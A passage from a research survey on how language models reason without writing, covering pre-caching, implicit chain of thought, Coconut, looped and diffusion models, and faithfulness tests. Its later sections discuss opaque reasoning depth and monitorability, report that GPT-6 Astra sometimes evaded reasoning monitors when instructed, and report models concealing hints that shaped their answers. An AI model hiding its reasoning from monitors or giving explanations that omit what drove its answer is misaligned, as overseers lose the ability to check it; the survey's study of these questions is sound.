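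Steering the models from an answer such as "eye" to one such as "heart" also made all 23 use "an" less and "a" more before the noun.

Planning also varies within a single task. Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on 60 short programming problems that it could solve. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote "sorted", eleven tokens before the "1". Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of adding a comma and the sorting rule. On similar problems, and even at neighbouring tokens, the model showed no detectable plan.

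### Preparing for later tokens or helping them by accident

Activations from one forward pass can help the model predict a later token even if it did not learn to prepare for that token. Wu and colleagues distinguished this accidental help (breadcrumbs) from learned preparation (pre-caching) by training restricted models, whose training did not reward a pass for helping a later one.

Their artificial task gives the model a random number xₙ at each position n, along with a switch zₙ that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The model must output

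yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ.

If p is small, the model usually only has to repeat xₙ. When the switch is on, it has to add up the sines of the ten previous numbers. A two-layer model does best if it computes sin(10xₙ) at every position in advance, even though that value doesn't help produce the output at position n.

Ordinary models learned to do this and performed far better than the restricted models. Probes recovered the sine of each number at its own position after the first layer, but recovered the sines of earlier numbers only after the second. This happened even at p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never needed.

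On real text, pre-caching mattered much less. GPT-2's prediction error rose from 3.28 to 3.40 under the restriction. A version that could not use earlier positions at all reached 5.33, so the restricted model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict only the next token, using the ordinary model's earlier activations. Its error was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens barely worsened ordinary GPT-2's next-token predictions. The growth with model size noted earlier came from a second family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

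*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* tested Gemma 2 with simple predictors of tokens up to five places ahead. These predictors relied less on features that arose more from pre-caching. This result supports the breadcrumbs explanation, but it is only a correlation and does not show which features Gemma itself uses to write later tokens.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models to generate text from a formal grammar and to find paths through a graph. In the grammar task, the activations before the first output token carried information mainly about the next few tokens. In path-finding, they also carried a good deal of information about later tokens, as expected when a wrong first step can make the goal unreachable.

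A feature can be both a breadcrumb and part of a plan. Haiku's "rabbit" features help it choose "like" as well as the final word, so they are useful immediately and might count as breadcrumbs. They are still a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because they shape the line to fit its ending. A model that does little pre-caching may therefore still plan.

The interventions show that a model can choose a token partly to lead to a later one. The plans they confirm mostly cover a few tokens, up to about a line of verse or code, while a chain of thought can run to thousands. The interventions also do not measure how often models plan in ordinary use, because researchers chose tasks where a plan would be easy to recognise. Larger models generally show more planning, but size is not the only factor, since Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme at the newline and the larger Llama-3.1-70B made almost no use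 of it.

Training may also affect how much a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen point out that models first learn from finished text, which supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". In reinforcement learning, the model must instead continue from its own output, including its mistakes, which may encourage more planning. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models further trained to follow instructions, but they did not test reinforcement learning separately.

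## Models built to reason without writing

A language model runs a forward pass for every token it writes, and a long chain of thought can take thousands of them. Researchers have therefore tried to move the reasoning into the activations. Some retrain an ordinary transformer until it can answer without writing out the steps. Others change the design to feed vectors back into the lower layers, whereas a standard transformer feeds back only tokens.

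### Training the written steps away

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, began with a "teacher" model that writes out long multiplication in full. Its activations form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each written token. The researchers took one vector per layer along the diagonal, from the lowest layer at the first written token to the top layer near the last. They then trained a system to do without the teacher:

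1. A student model learned to give the answer from the question and the teacher's vectors, without seeing the written steps.
2. A second model, the emulator, learned to predict those vectors from the question alone.
3. The researchers joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on final answers, which left it free to depart from the teacher's method.

GPT-2 Medium, trained this way, multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 96% of the time. The same model trained only on questions and answers was correct 2% of the time. On the GSM8K word problems, the new method reached just 22%.

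A simpler method followed. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained a model to write its steps and then deleted them from the training examples a few tokens at a time. For 12 × 34, the full example is "2 1 × 4 3 = 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4". All the numbers are written backwards, so the steps are 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. Later examples leave out the 8, then the 4, and so on until the answer comes straight after the question. If x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the steps and y is the answer, the model learns to minimise

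−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x),

where s, the number of deleted tokens, grows during training until it reaches m. The table shows the percentage of products that GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers, got right.

| Digits in each number | Tokens in the full steps | Steps written | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| 5 | 74 | 100 | 1 | 95 |
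| 7 | 148 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| 9 | 246 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

On nine-digit numbers, the retrained model was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote its steps.

The 81 single-digit products in a nine-digit multiplication do not depend on one another, and the model writes the answer one digit at a time, lowest digit first, so each pass can build on the digits already written. Multiplying long numbers is also within TC0, the class that bounds what a transformer can compute when it answers at once. The result therefore does not show that 12 layers can carry out 246 dependent steps. The experiment is more informative about training. The same network failed completely when it learned from answers alone, so suitable weights existed, but ordinary training did not find them without the written steps as a guide.

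Reasoning for word problems was harder to internalise. Mistral 7B solved 38% of GSM8K problems after training on answers only, 51% after training that gradually removed the written steps, and 68% when it wrote the steps out. For Phi-3 3.8B the figures were 28%, 31% and 74%, so gradual removal lost nearly all the benefit of written steps.

Training was slow and fragile. Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens per pass through the data, and training failed when they tried sixteen. Accuracy could collapse after a deletion. To help the model recover, they occasionally deleted extra tokens ahead of schedule, and after each deletion they reset the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Even so, of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, only one succeeded. Deleting steps from the end instead of the beginning worked much worse. They suspect that the model can spread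 the work of early steps across the positions of the question, whereas the last steps depend on everything before them.

### Feeding a vector back in place of a word

Deleting the steps also gives up the serial depth that written tokens provide. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried to keep that depth without the words. Their method, Coconut, uses the top-layer vector, which they call a "continuous thought", directly as the next input instead of turning it into a token. Special tokens mark where the continuous thoughts begin and end. Each thought runs through all the layers, so six thoughts add six passes of depth.

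Coconut, too, needs written steps during training. The model first learns to write its reasoning. The researchers then replace the steps in order, each with one or two thoughts, until no written steps remain. They score the model only on the text after the thoughts, so a thought does not have to encode the step it replaced. When they trained with thoughts and no written steps from the start, the model solved 14.4% of GSM8K problems, slightly fewer than a model trained to answer directly.

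The table gives GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented categories. Each puzzle lists statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model has to find a chain of statements that leads from a name to the right category.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
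| Coconut's stages, with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |

Hao and colleagues examined the thoughts by making the model switch back to words early and looking at the probabilities of its next word. In one puzzle, Alex belonged to four categories. After one thought, the model spread its probability over all four, with "lempus" highest at 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through "grimpus" rather than "lempus". The researchers compare this to breadth-first search, which follows several paths at once and drops those that lead nowhere, whereas a written chain has to commit to one path.

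The two controls in the last rows of the table count against this explanation, because neither feeds any vector back, yet both do almost as well as Coconut on ProsQA. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) also found the search pattern in a pause-token model. When they deleted Coconut's thoughts at test time, its ProsQA score fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%, so the model did not need the thoughts in which the search supposedly took place.

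On GSM8K, the same deletion cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. The thoughts clearly matter here, but the drop exaggerates how much. A model that has always had thoughts before its answer may do worse simply because they are missing, and a model trained on answers alone scores well above 7.7%. The pause-token control is a fairer comparison, and it shows that feeding vectors back adds about 10 points.

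In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question. Swapping written reasoning lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the MMLU exam from 62.8% to 43.4%, while swapping Coconut's thoughts barely changed it, from 60.9% to 61.0%. They conclude that the thoughts are placeholders, which is too strong for their evidence. The models had learned to use thoughts on logic puzzles but were tested on an exam where written reasoning seldom helps much, so the thoughts may have been of little use there.

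In practice, longer chains of thoughts have not helped. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained Coconut with between 6 and 21 thoughts. Accuracy was 32.65% with both 6 and 21 thoughts and never above 33.5%, while the speedup fell from 3.1 times to 1.4 times. Coconut is also slow to train. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once because they are all available in advance, but each thought depends on the one before, so n thoughts take n + 1 sequential passes.

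Later methods give the unwritten thoughts more guidance during training. CODI trains a model's thoughts to match its own written reasoning, and *SIM-CoT* (2025) supervises them step by step, which makes training more stable. In Aswal and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 trained with CODI scored 41.8% on GSM8K, nearly the same as the 41.9% it scored when it wrote out its reasoning. This is the best result for unwritten thoughts in these experiments, but GPT-2 is a very small model, and larger models now solve these problems easily.

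### Running the same layers more than once

Suppose a model has 32 layers and runs them twice for each token. In the second round, layer 1 receives the output of layer 32, just as a 33rd layer would. The longest chain of steps is 64 layers long, and the computation per token is about the same as in an ordinary 64-layer model. Raschka points out that the cache of earlier activations doesn't shrink either, because each round produces different activations and needs its own entries. The looped model needs less memory for weights because it has only half as many, but this also leaves it fewer weights in which to store facts and methods.

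A looped model is also much easier to deepen after training. Whoever runs it can add another round by changing one number, because the round reuses existing weights, while adding a layer requires training new ones. Whether the extra round improves the answers depends on whether training prepared the model for it.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a 3.5-billion-parameter model for this purpose. Two layers read the input, four layers form a loop, and two more produce the output. If e is the output of the first two layers and R is the looped block, the model starts from a random state s₀ and computes

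sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

as many times as required. Supplying e in every round keeps the loop tied to the input and makes it stable. During training, the number of rounds varied at random around an average of 32, at which the model is effectively 132 layers deep. To save memory, the researchers adjusted the weights using only the last few rounds.

More rounds improved the model's answers up to a point. As the number of rounds increased across four settings, accuracy on easy school science questions rose from 49.1% to 65.1%, 69.5% and 69.9%. According to Raschka, the model stopped improving after about eight rounds on HellaSwag, a test of everyday plausibility, but kept improving on GSM8K and programming. This fits the idea that calculations need more depth than common sense. The low scores at few rounds are weaker evidence, because a model trained for about 32 rounds may not have finished its computation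 after only a few.

With many rounds, the model uses as much computation as an ordinary model of 50 billion parameters. It still scored below OLMo-7B-0724, a conventional model trained on more than three times as much text, which got 74.3% on the same science questions.

Ouro, a later family of looped models, uses four rounds. The larger of its two main models has 48 layers, so four rounds amount to 192 layers of computation. Ouro's developers trained models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, and report in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) that these models match conventional ones of up to 12 billion parameters. Based on controlled experiments, they attribute this to better use of knowledge rather than more knowledge, as expected from a design that adds steps without adding weights.

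Each further round adds less than the last. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped a four-layer model up to 12 times and fitted its accuracy with

accuracy = α log D + β,

where D is the number of layers counted with repeats. Going from 4 to 8 layers therefore helps as much as going from 24 to 48. On a group of elementary reasoning tasks, depth from loops was worth 1.19 times as much as depth from new layers.

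Developers of larger models have settled on few rounds. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model from July 2026, runs 22 layers twice, because a third round brought little improvement for its cost. The 20-billion-parameter Loopie also uses two, according to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026). In small-scale experiments that the post cites, plain looped models got worse somewhere between three and six rounds and collapsed at nine, though a stabilised version trained with up to twelve. (The post's author had Claude Fable compile this part of the survey and had not read most of the papers.)

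### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model used looped layers, similar to the design from Geiping's group. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that monitoring written reasoning was fragile and that the trend was negative, for reasons that do not depend on architecture.

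This statement puts a limit on Astra's depth but doesn't explain how OpenAI achieved it. Raschka notes that OpenAI might just have used twice as many ordinary layers. He still thinks looping is highly likely, and attributes most of Astra's strength to better training and data. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* offers a guess of three or four rounds of looping, assuming that a single round is somewhat shallower than GPT-4. OpenAI researchers say they limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*. Pachocki promised more details of the design.

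Astra still writes a chain of thought, and its loop adds computation before each token in that chain. Kahn's article also describes a looped model as one whose only readable output is the final answer, which is not true of Astra.

There is little reason to think looping makes a model of a given depth harder to oversee. A 32-layer block run twice can carry out no more unwritten steps in sequence than 64 separate layers. The post's author would expect the looped model to be slightly easier to monitor, since repeating the weights restricts what it can compute.

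Critics worry more about future increases in depth. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a depth "dial" that happens to be set low. He asked whether OpenAI could run Astra at much greater depth with little or no extra training, and whether it would perform much better. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. Published models tend to use two to four rounds, which is evidence against a rush to hundreds, but nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this pattern holds for models of Astra's size.

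Researchers also disagree about how much depth is safe. In an earlier proposal, Fabien Roger counted a model as relying mainly on text if it never runs more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. By his estimate, GPT-3 uses about 400 per pass, so his limit would allow about 250 passes in a row. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, considers such limits far too loose. Specialists in circuit complexity told him that a bound on depth guarantees little unless it is very low.

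Even a factor of two may matter. The post cites an estimate that a model's no-CoT time horizon doubles when its number of layers is multiplied by 1.3. If that is right, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long. But the estimate comes from open models that also differed in other ways, and according to the post, repeated layers would probably help less than new ones.

OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra could sometimes evade the systems that read its reasoning when instructed to, though the company saw no sign of messages concealed in innocent-looking text. Axios adds in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. None of this suggests that looping in particular is the cause. Raschka attributes the decline in monitorability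 mostly to shorter and less informative reasoning, which a more capable model might produce with or without looping because it has fewer mistakes to correct.

### Passing a vector from each token to the next

A looped model repeats its layers for one token, then writes that token and starts the next pass at the first layer. Two designs from 2026 also pass a vector forward from the previous token. Unlike Coconut, they still write ordinary text and pass the vector alongside it.

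The *Latent Recurrent Transformer* of Huang, He and colleagues (2026) takes the activations of one of the higher layers at each token and supplies them to every layer at the next. If m is that vector and x is the input to a layer, the layer works with

αx + γm,

where training sets the weights α and γ. A second connection adds m to the information that attention uses. Because the model has already computed m, each token still takes one pass, and writing is only 9% slower.

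The *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) feeds the top-layer vector back into the bottom of the model. The next token's embedding, normally the input there, controls how much of each part of that vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation of a forward pass.

Training is the difficult part, because a model with a link from each token to the next would have to process a 2,000-token training text in 2,000 successive passes, while an ordinary transformer needs one. Both groups instead approximate the chain in only a few passes.

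Huang and colleagues first run the whole text through the model as usual and store the activations. They then recompute all odd-numbered positions in parallel, using the stored activations of neighbouring positions, and after that all even-numbered positions, using the updated ones. Because the model computes each token twice, training takes about twice as much computation per token. Even with total computation held equal, their models of 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters predicted text better than standard transformers and matched a model with three loops.

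Wang and colleagues shifted all the top-layer vectors one position to the right, combined them with the tokens and ran the whole text again. Two passes teach the model to use a vector from one token back, and three passes teach it to use one from two tokens back. To save computation, they trained normally for the first 75% of the run. When they used only single and double passes after that, the model became unstable once the chain of vectors grew longer than in training. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed this, and the model stayed stable for a thousand steps. Their billion-parameter models performed about as well as standard ones trained on 1.5 times as much text.

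These models can do more hidden reasoning than their speed suggests. Wang and colleagues correctly say that their model's total depth when writing is no greater than a standard transformer's, since both run all their layers once per token. But in a standard transformer, any chain of steps longer than the number of layers has to pass through the written words, which people can read. In Wang and colleagues' model, the chain can pass through vectors instead, so the depth that nobody can read grows with the length of the text. In a 20-layer model, 100 tokens would allow a hidden chain of up to 2,000 layers.

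The trained model seems to use little of this. After three passes over a text, further passes hardly changed its activations, so vectors from more than a few tokens back had almost no influence by this route. That result comes from predicting ordinary text, and reinforcement learning on hard problems might reward longer hidden chains. Feeding the vectors back often shortened the model's written reasoning on mathematics, which hints that they already replace some of it, although Raschka notes that this effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions.

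### Revising a whole passage at once

Diffusion language models can fill in a passage in any order. At each step they predict every position at once, keep the highest-confidence predictions and reset the others, and after many steps the passage is complete. Each step is a full pass through the layers, and tokens at the end of the passage can influence those at the beginning.

The answer can therefore appear before the reasoning is finished. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, recorded the top prediction at each position while LLaDA-8B solved GSM8K problems. For the problems the model eventually got right, the table shows how often the correct answer was already the top prediction at the answer's position.

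| How the model chose which tokens to keep | After a quarter of the steps | After half |
|---|---|---|
| The most confident, in blocks of 32 tokens | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" placed near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| At random, anywhere in the passage | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The often-quoted figure of 97% thus depends on the procedure. In the first two rows, the model completes eight blocks in order, much like an ordinary model writing from left to right. Without a marked place for the answer, it usually reaches the answer late. The figures also count the first time the right answer was the model's top prediction, even if it later switched to another.

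Stopping early gives better evidence that the answer had settled. The researchers let the model fill in all the remaining tokens at once as soon as its first choice for the answer was far enough ahead of the second. This reduced the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 with almost no loss of accuracy. They also observed that answer tokens changed less often than reasoning tokens and settled sooner. The reasoning may still have been necessary, because unfinished reasoning already occupied the other positions and the model could use it when predicting the answer.

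Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma applies the method to a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. It refines 256 tokens at a time in at most 48 steps. Each step passes to the next the current tokens and, for each position, the average of the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This average is a vector that can represent several candidate tokens at once.

Its opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that avoids readable text, depends on how one classifies these intermediate states. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated upper bounds for both cases:

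| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The largest figure assumes all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would bring it down to about a third.

To find out which case applies, the researchers kept only the few most probable tokens in the vector at each position. With the top eight, or with every token above 3% probability, the model did as well as before on mathematics, science and programming. Most of the tokens above a probability threshold were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. The top eight included many that made no sense, apparently because the model often gave its first choice nearly all the probability, so the other seven were arbitrary.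 These results are good evidence for the lower figure.

People may be able to read each step without understanding how it leads to the next. Engels and colleagues found cases where DiffusionGemma reasoned out of order or used intermediate text that didn't appear in its final output. Someone who sees only the final output would miss this. Still, monitors could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's. The researchers warn that a different design or heavy reinforcement learning could make the intermediate states much harder to read.

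### Whether to keep the reasoning readable

The main argument for silent reasoning is efficiency. Hao and colleagues argue that most words in a chain of thought only make it fluent, while a few difficult ones need far more computation than a single pass provides. Geiping and colleagues add that a looped model needs no examples of written reasoning and uses less memory for long texts, and that some thinking, such as spatial thinking, is hard to put into words. Kahn also mentions a commercial motive, since competitors cannot copy reasoning that never appears as text.

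Critics of these models argue that written reasoning gives people a way to check what a model is doing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Defenders of looping reply that a chain of thought was never guaranteed to describe everything inside the model, and that more capable models of any kind will need to write less.

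How much computation looped models save is uncertain. Kahn cites studies in which they matched standard models with 50 to 90% less computation. *SMELT*, a September paper that Raschka summarises, made a stricter comparison between models with equal computation per token, parameter counts and memory for earlier tokens. It estimates a saving of 7 to 18% in training. Its model runs half of its layers only twice, so a developer can have that saving and still rely on written reasoning for anything long.

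Larger savings would require replacing the text itself, and the results there are weaker. Mistral lost 17 points on GSM8K when its reasoning steps were removed, and more thoughts did not make Coconut more accurate. A company that insists on readable reasoning therefore gives up little at present. If someone finds a way to make long hidden chains useful, that company will give up more and could fall behind rivals that don't keep to text. For this reason, Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, with precise technical specifications.

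## Changing the written reasoning to see whether the answer follows

Readable reasoning helps people check a model's answers only if the answers depend on it. Researchers can test this because a model will continue from any text they supply as its reasoning. They cut a chain of thought short, put a mistake into it or reword it, and then let the model answer. If the answer depends on the written reasoning, damaging that reasoning should change the answer.

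### The tests of 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran these tests on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, which wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question. They cut each chain before the first sentence and after each sentence, and asked for an answer each time. They plotted how often that answer matched the one given after the full chain. The area above this curve is 0 if cutting never changes the answer, and it grows the more the model's answers depend on the written reasoning.

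In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of Huhulians own at least four. When the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

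| Task | Area when cut | Area with a mistake | Accuracy without → with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 → 71 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 → 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 → 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 → 84 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 → 90 |
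| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96 |

Reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the AQuA questions, but to fewer than 10% in each of the three science sets with the lowest rates. It also changed many answers on LogiQA, but accuracy there rose by only one point. The mistake test gives higher figures on every task, perhaps partly because the model wrote new reasoning after the mistake, and new reasoning can lead to a different answer by chance.

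For the third test, a model that was not given the question reworded the beginning of the chain. Accuracy hardly changed, so the original wording probably did not carry useful information beyond its meaning.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion one. The same pattern held for sums of 2 to 16 numbers, and each model also depended less on its steps when the sum was easier. Models well below 13 billion parameters gained little from reasoning. Dependence on the written reasoning therefore varies with how hard the task is for the particular model, and Lanham and colleagues suggest using a less capable model when people need the reasoning to explain the answer.

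### Reasoning models repair the damage

Later models write much longer chains and often correct themselves. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models at five points, from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way through. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own chain eight times. In most cases the models recovered almost completely, and the two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps with reasoning between them.

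When a model's answer survives a planted mistake, the text written after the mistake may have saved it. The logic of the 2023 tests, by which a surviving answer suggests that the model ignored the text, therefore doesn't apply here, because these models detected the changes and recovered from them in later text. After a false claim about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and derived the correct relation. After a Wikipedia paragraph was inserted, the chains of Alibaba's QwQ-32B grew by 167% on average.

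Accuracy fell most consistently when another model reworded the whole chain so far while keeping its meaning. The rewording removed many expressions of doubt, which made up about 15% of the sentences in untouched chains and 7% in reworded ones, and the models continued in the more confident style. Rewording the first tenth of a chain shortened the reasoning by about 60% in four of five models. The model from 2023 wrote only a few sentences, so it probably did little self-correction that rewording could remove.

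von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved. Recovery may be much less reliable on problems that a model can barely solve.

### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used truncation to follow a model's answer through its reasoning. They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at medium and high effort. After each sentence, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and the beginning of a reply, such as `{"answer": "`, so that the model had to answer immediately. This gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning and Aᵢ the answer after sentence i. The last change comes at

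t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁.

Whatever the model writes after sentence t* + 1 leaves the forced answer as it is.

The forced answers often changed only briefly. On questions with a numerical answer, they switched about 7 to 14 times per chain and often switched back within three sentences. The researchers therefore made a second count that included only changes lasting several sentences. The table uses this second count to show the percentage of questions on which the answer never changed.

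| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss, medium | gpt-oss, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0 | 59.2 | 65.3 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 63.6 |
| Numerical answer | 23.5 | 24.8 | 27.3 | 37.5 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 99.6 | 97.3 |
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 97.1 | 96.1 |

The paper's headline result is that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, averaged across very different tasks. The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed most of its numerical answers. Some of the gap between numerical and multiple-choice questions comes from their format, since a first guess among four options has a fair chance of matching the final answer and a guessed number has almost none.

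Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average after its answer last changed. That was 43% of the chain on multiple-choice questions and 52% on numerical ones. These averages apparently leave out questions on which the answer never changed, where the entire chain would count as surplus.

The earlier part of the chain was often essential. Stopping Qwen3-4B's reasoning almost immediately lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on numerical ones. Stopping the reasoning once a probe classified the answer as stable saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by at most two points.

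An answer that never changes may also be wrong from the start. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the answer never changed on 48.9% of questions, although the model got only 5.2% right. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the answer never changed on 27.2%, and only a third of the text came after the last change.

### What a surviving answer can mean

Suppose a model is solving (14 + 9 − 5) × 2 and someone stops it after "14 + 9 = 23". If it answers 36, it may have settled on 36 before it wrote anything, or it may have done the subtraction and the doubling in the pass that produced the answer. Stopping the reasoning early doesn't show which happened, even if the model is forced to answer after every sentence. Twenty identical answers could come from one early decision or from twenty separate easy calculations. The word "decide" in the title of Datta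 and colleagues' paper is therefore stronger than their method can support.

Reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged may still have been a useful check. In a discussion of the forum post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, one of its authors gives the example of a model that spends some time confirming a hunch. The check might have changed the answer on perhaps 1 to 10% of similar problems. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when the model already held a strong belief about a question, its answers mostly stayed the same with and without reasoning, as one would expect if the reasoning often confirms a first impression.

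Truncation can make reasoning look more post-hoc than it is, while a planted error can make the answer look more dependent on the text than it normally is. If someone changes 23 to 24 and the model ends with 38, the edited text has overridden whatever the model would otherwise have computed. But without the edit, the text and the activations might both have contained 23, and the experiment doesn't show which of them the model would have used.

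### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Other researchers change the question and let the model write its own reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models cues that pointed to a particular answer, such as a supposed expert's opinion or worked examples whose correct options followed a positional pattern. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written explanations never mentioned them.

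A group at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, always hinting at a wrong option. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a weak predictor of this rate, and the kind of hint mattered more. Models mentioned 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited a Stanford professor. The lowest rate for any kind of hint, 35.5%, was for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier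 conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic test, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the grader accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. Under a second grading method, the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3%. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since Young compared one run with the hint and one without. Answers switched to the target option in about 3% of runs when that option was merely moved to first place, compared with 11% when the prompt included the claim about an earlier conversation.

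The final reply shown to users often omits information in the reasoning. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning chains but only 28.6% of the final replies. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

A hint can influence a model's answer through the text of its reasoning, even when that text never mentions the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) took chains of this kind in which the model had given the hinted wrong answer. The researchers copied the first few sentences of a chain into a prompt that contained only the question, without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with more and more sentences. The model generally gave the hinted answer more often as the copied part grew. The final sentences are weak evidence because they may simply state the answer, but the effect built up gradually over the chain.

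*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* explains this as a slight pressure on many small choices, such as which fact to bring up or whether to reconsider a step. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) also found that hints the model doesn't mention can change its answer by changing its reasoning. The written reasoning can therefore lead to the answer without fully explaining why the model reached it.

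### The same answer to opposite questions

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for contradictions between models' answers without using hints (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

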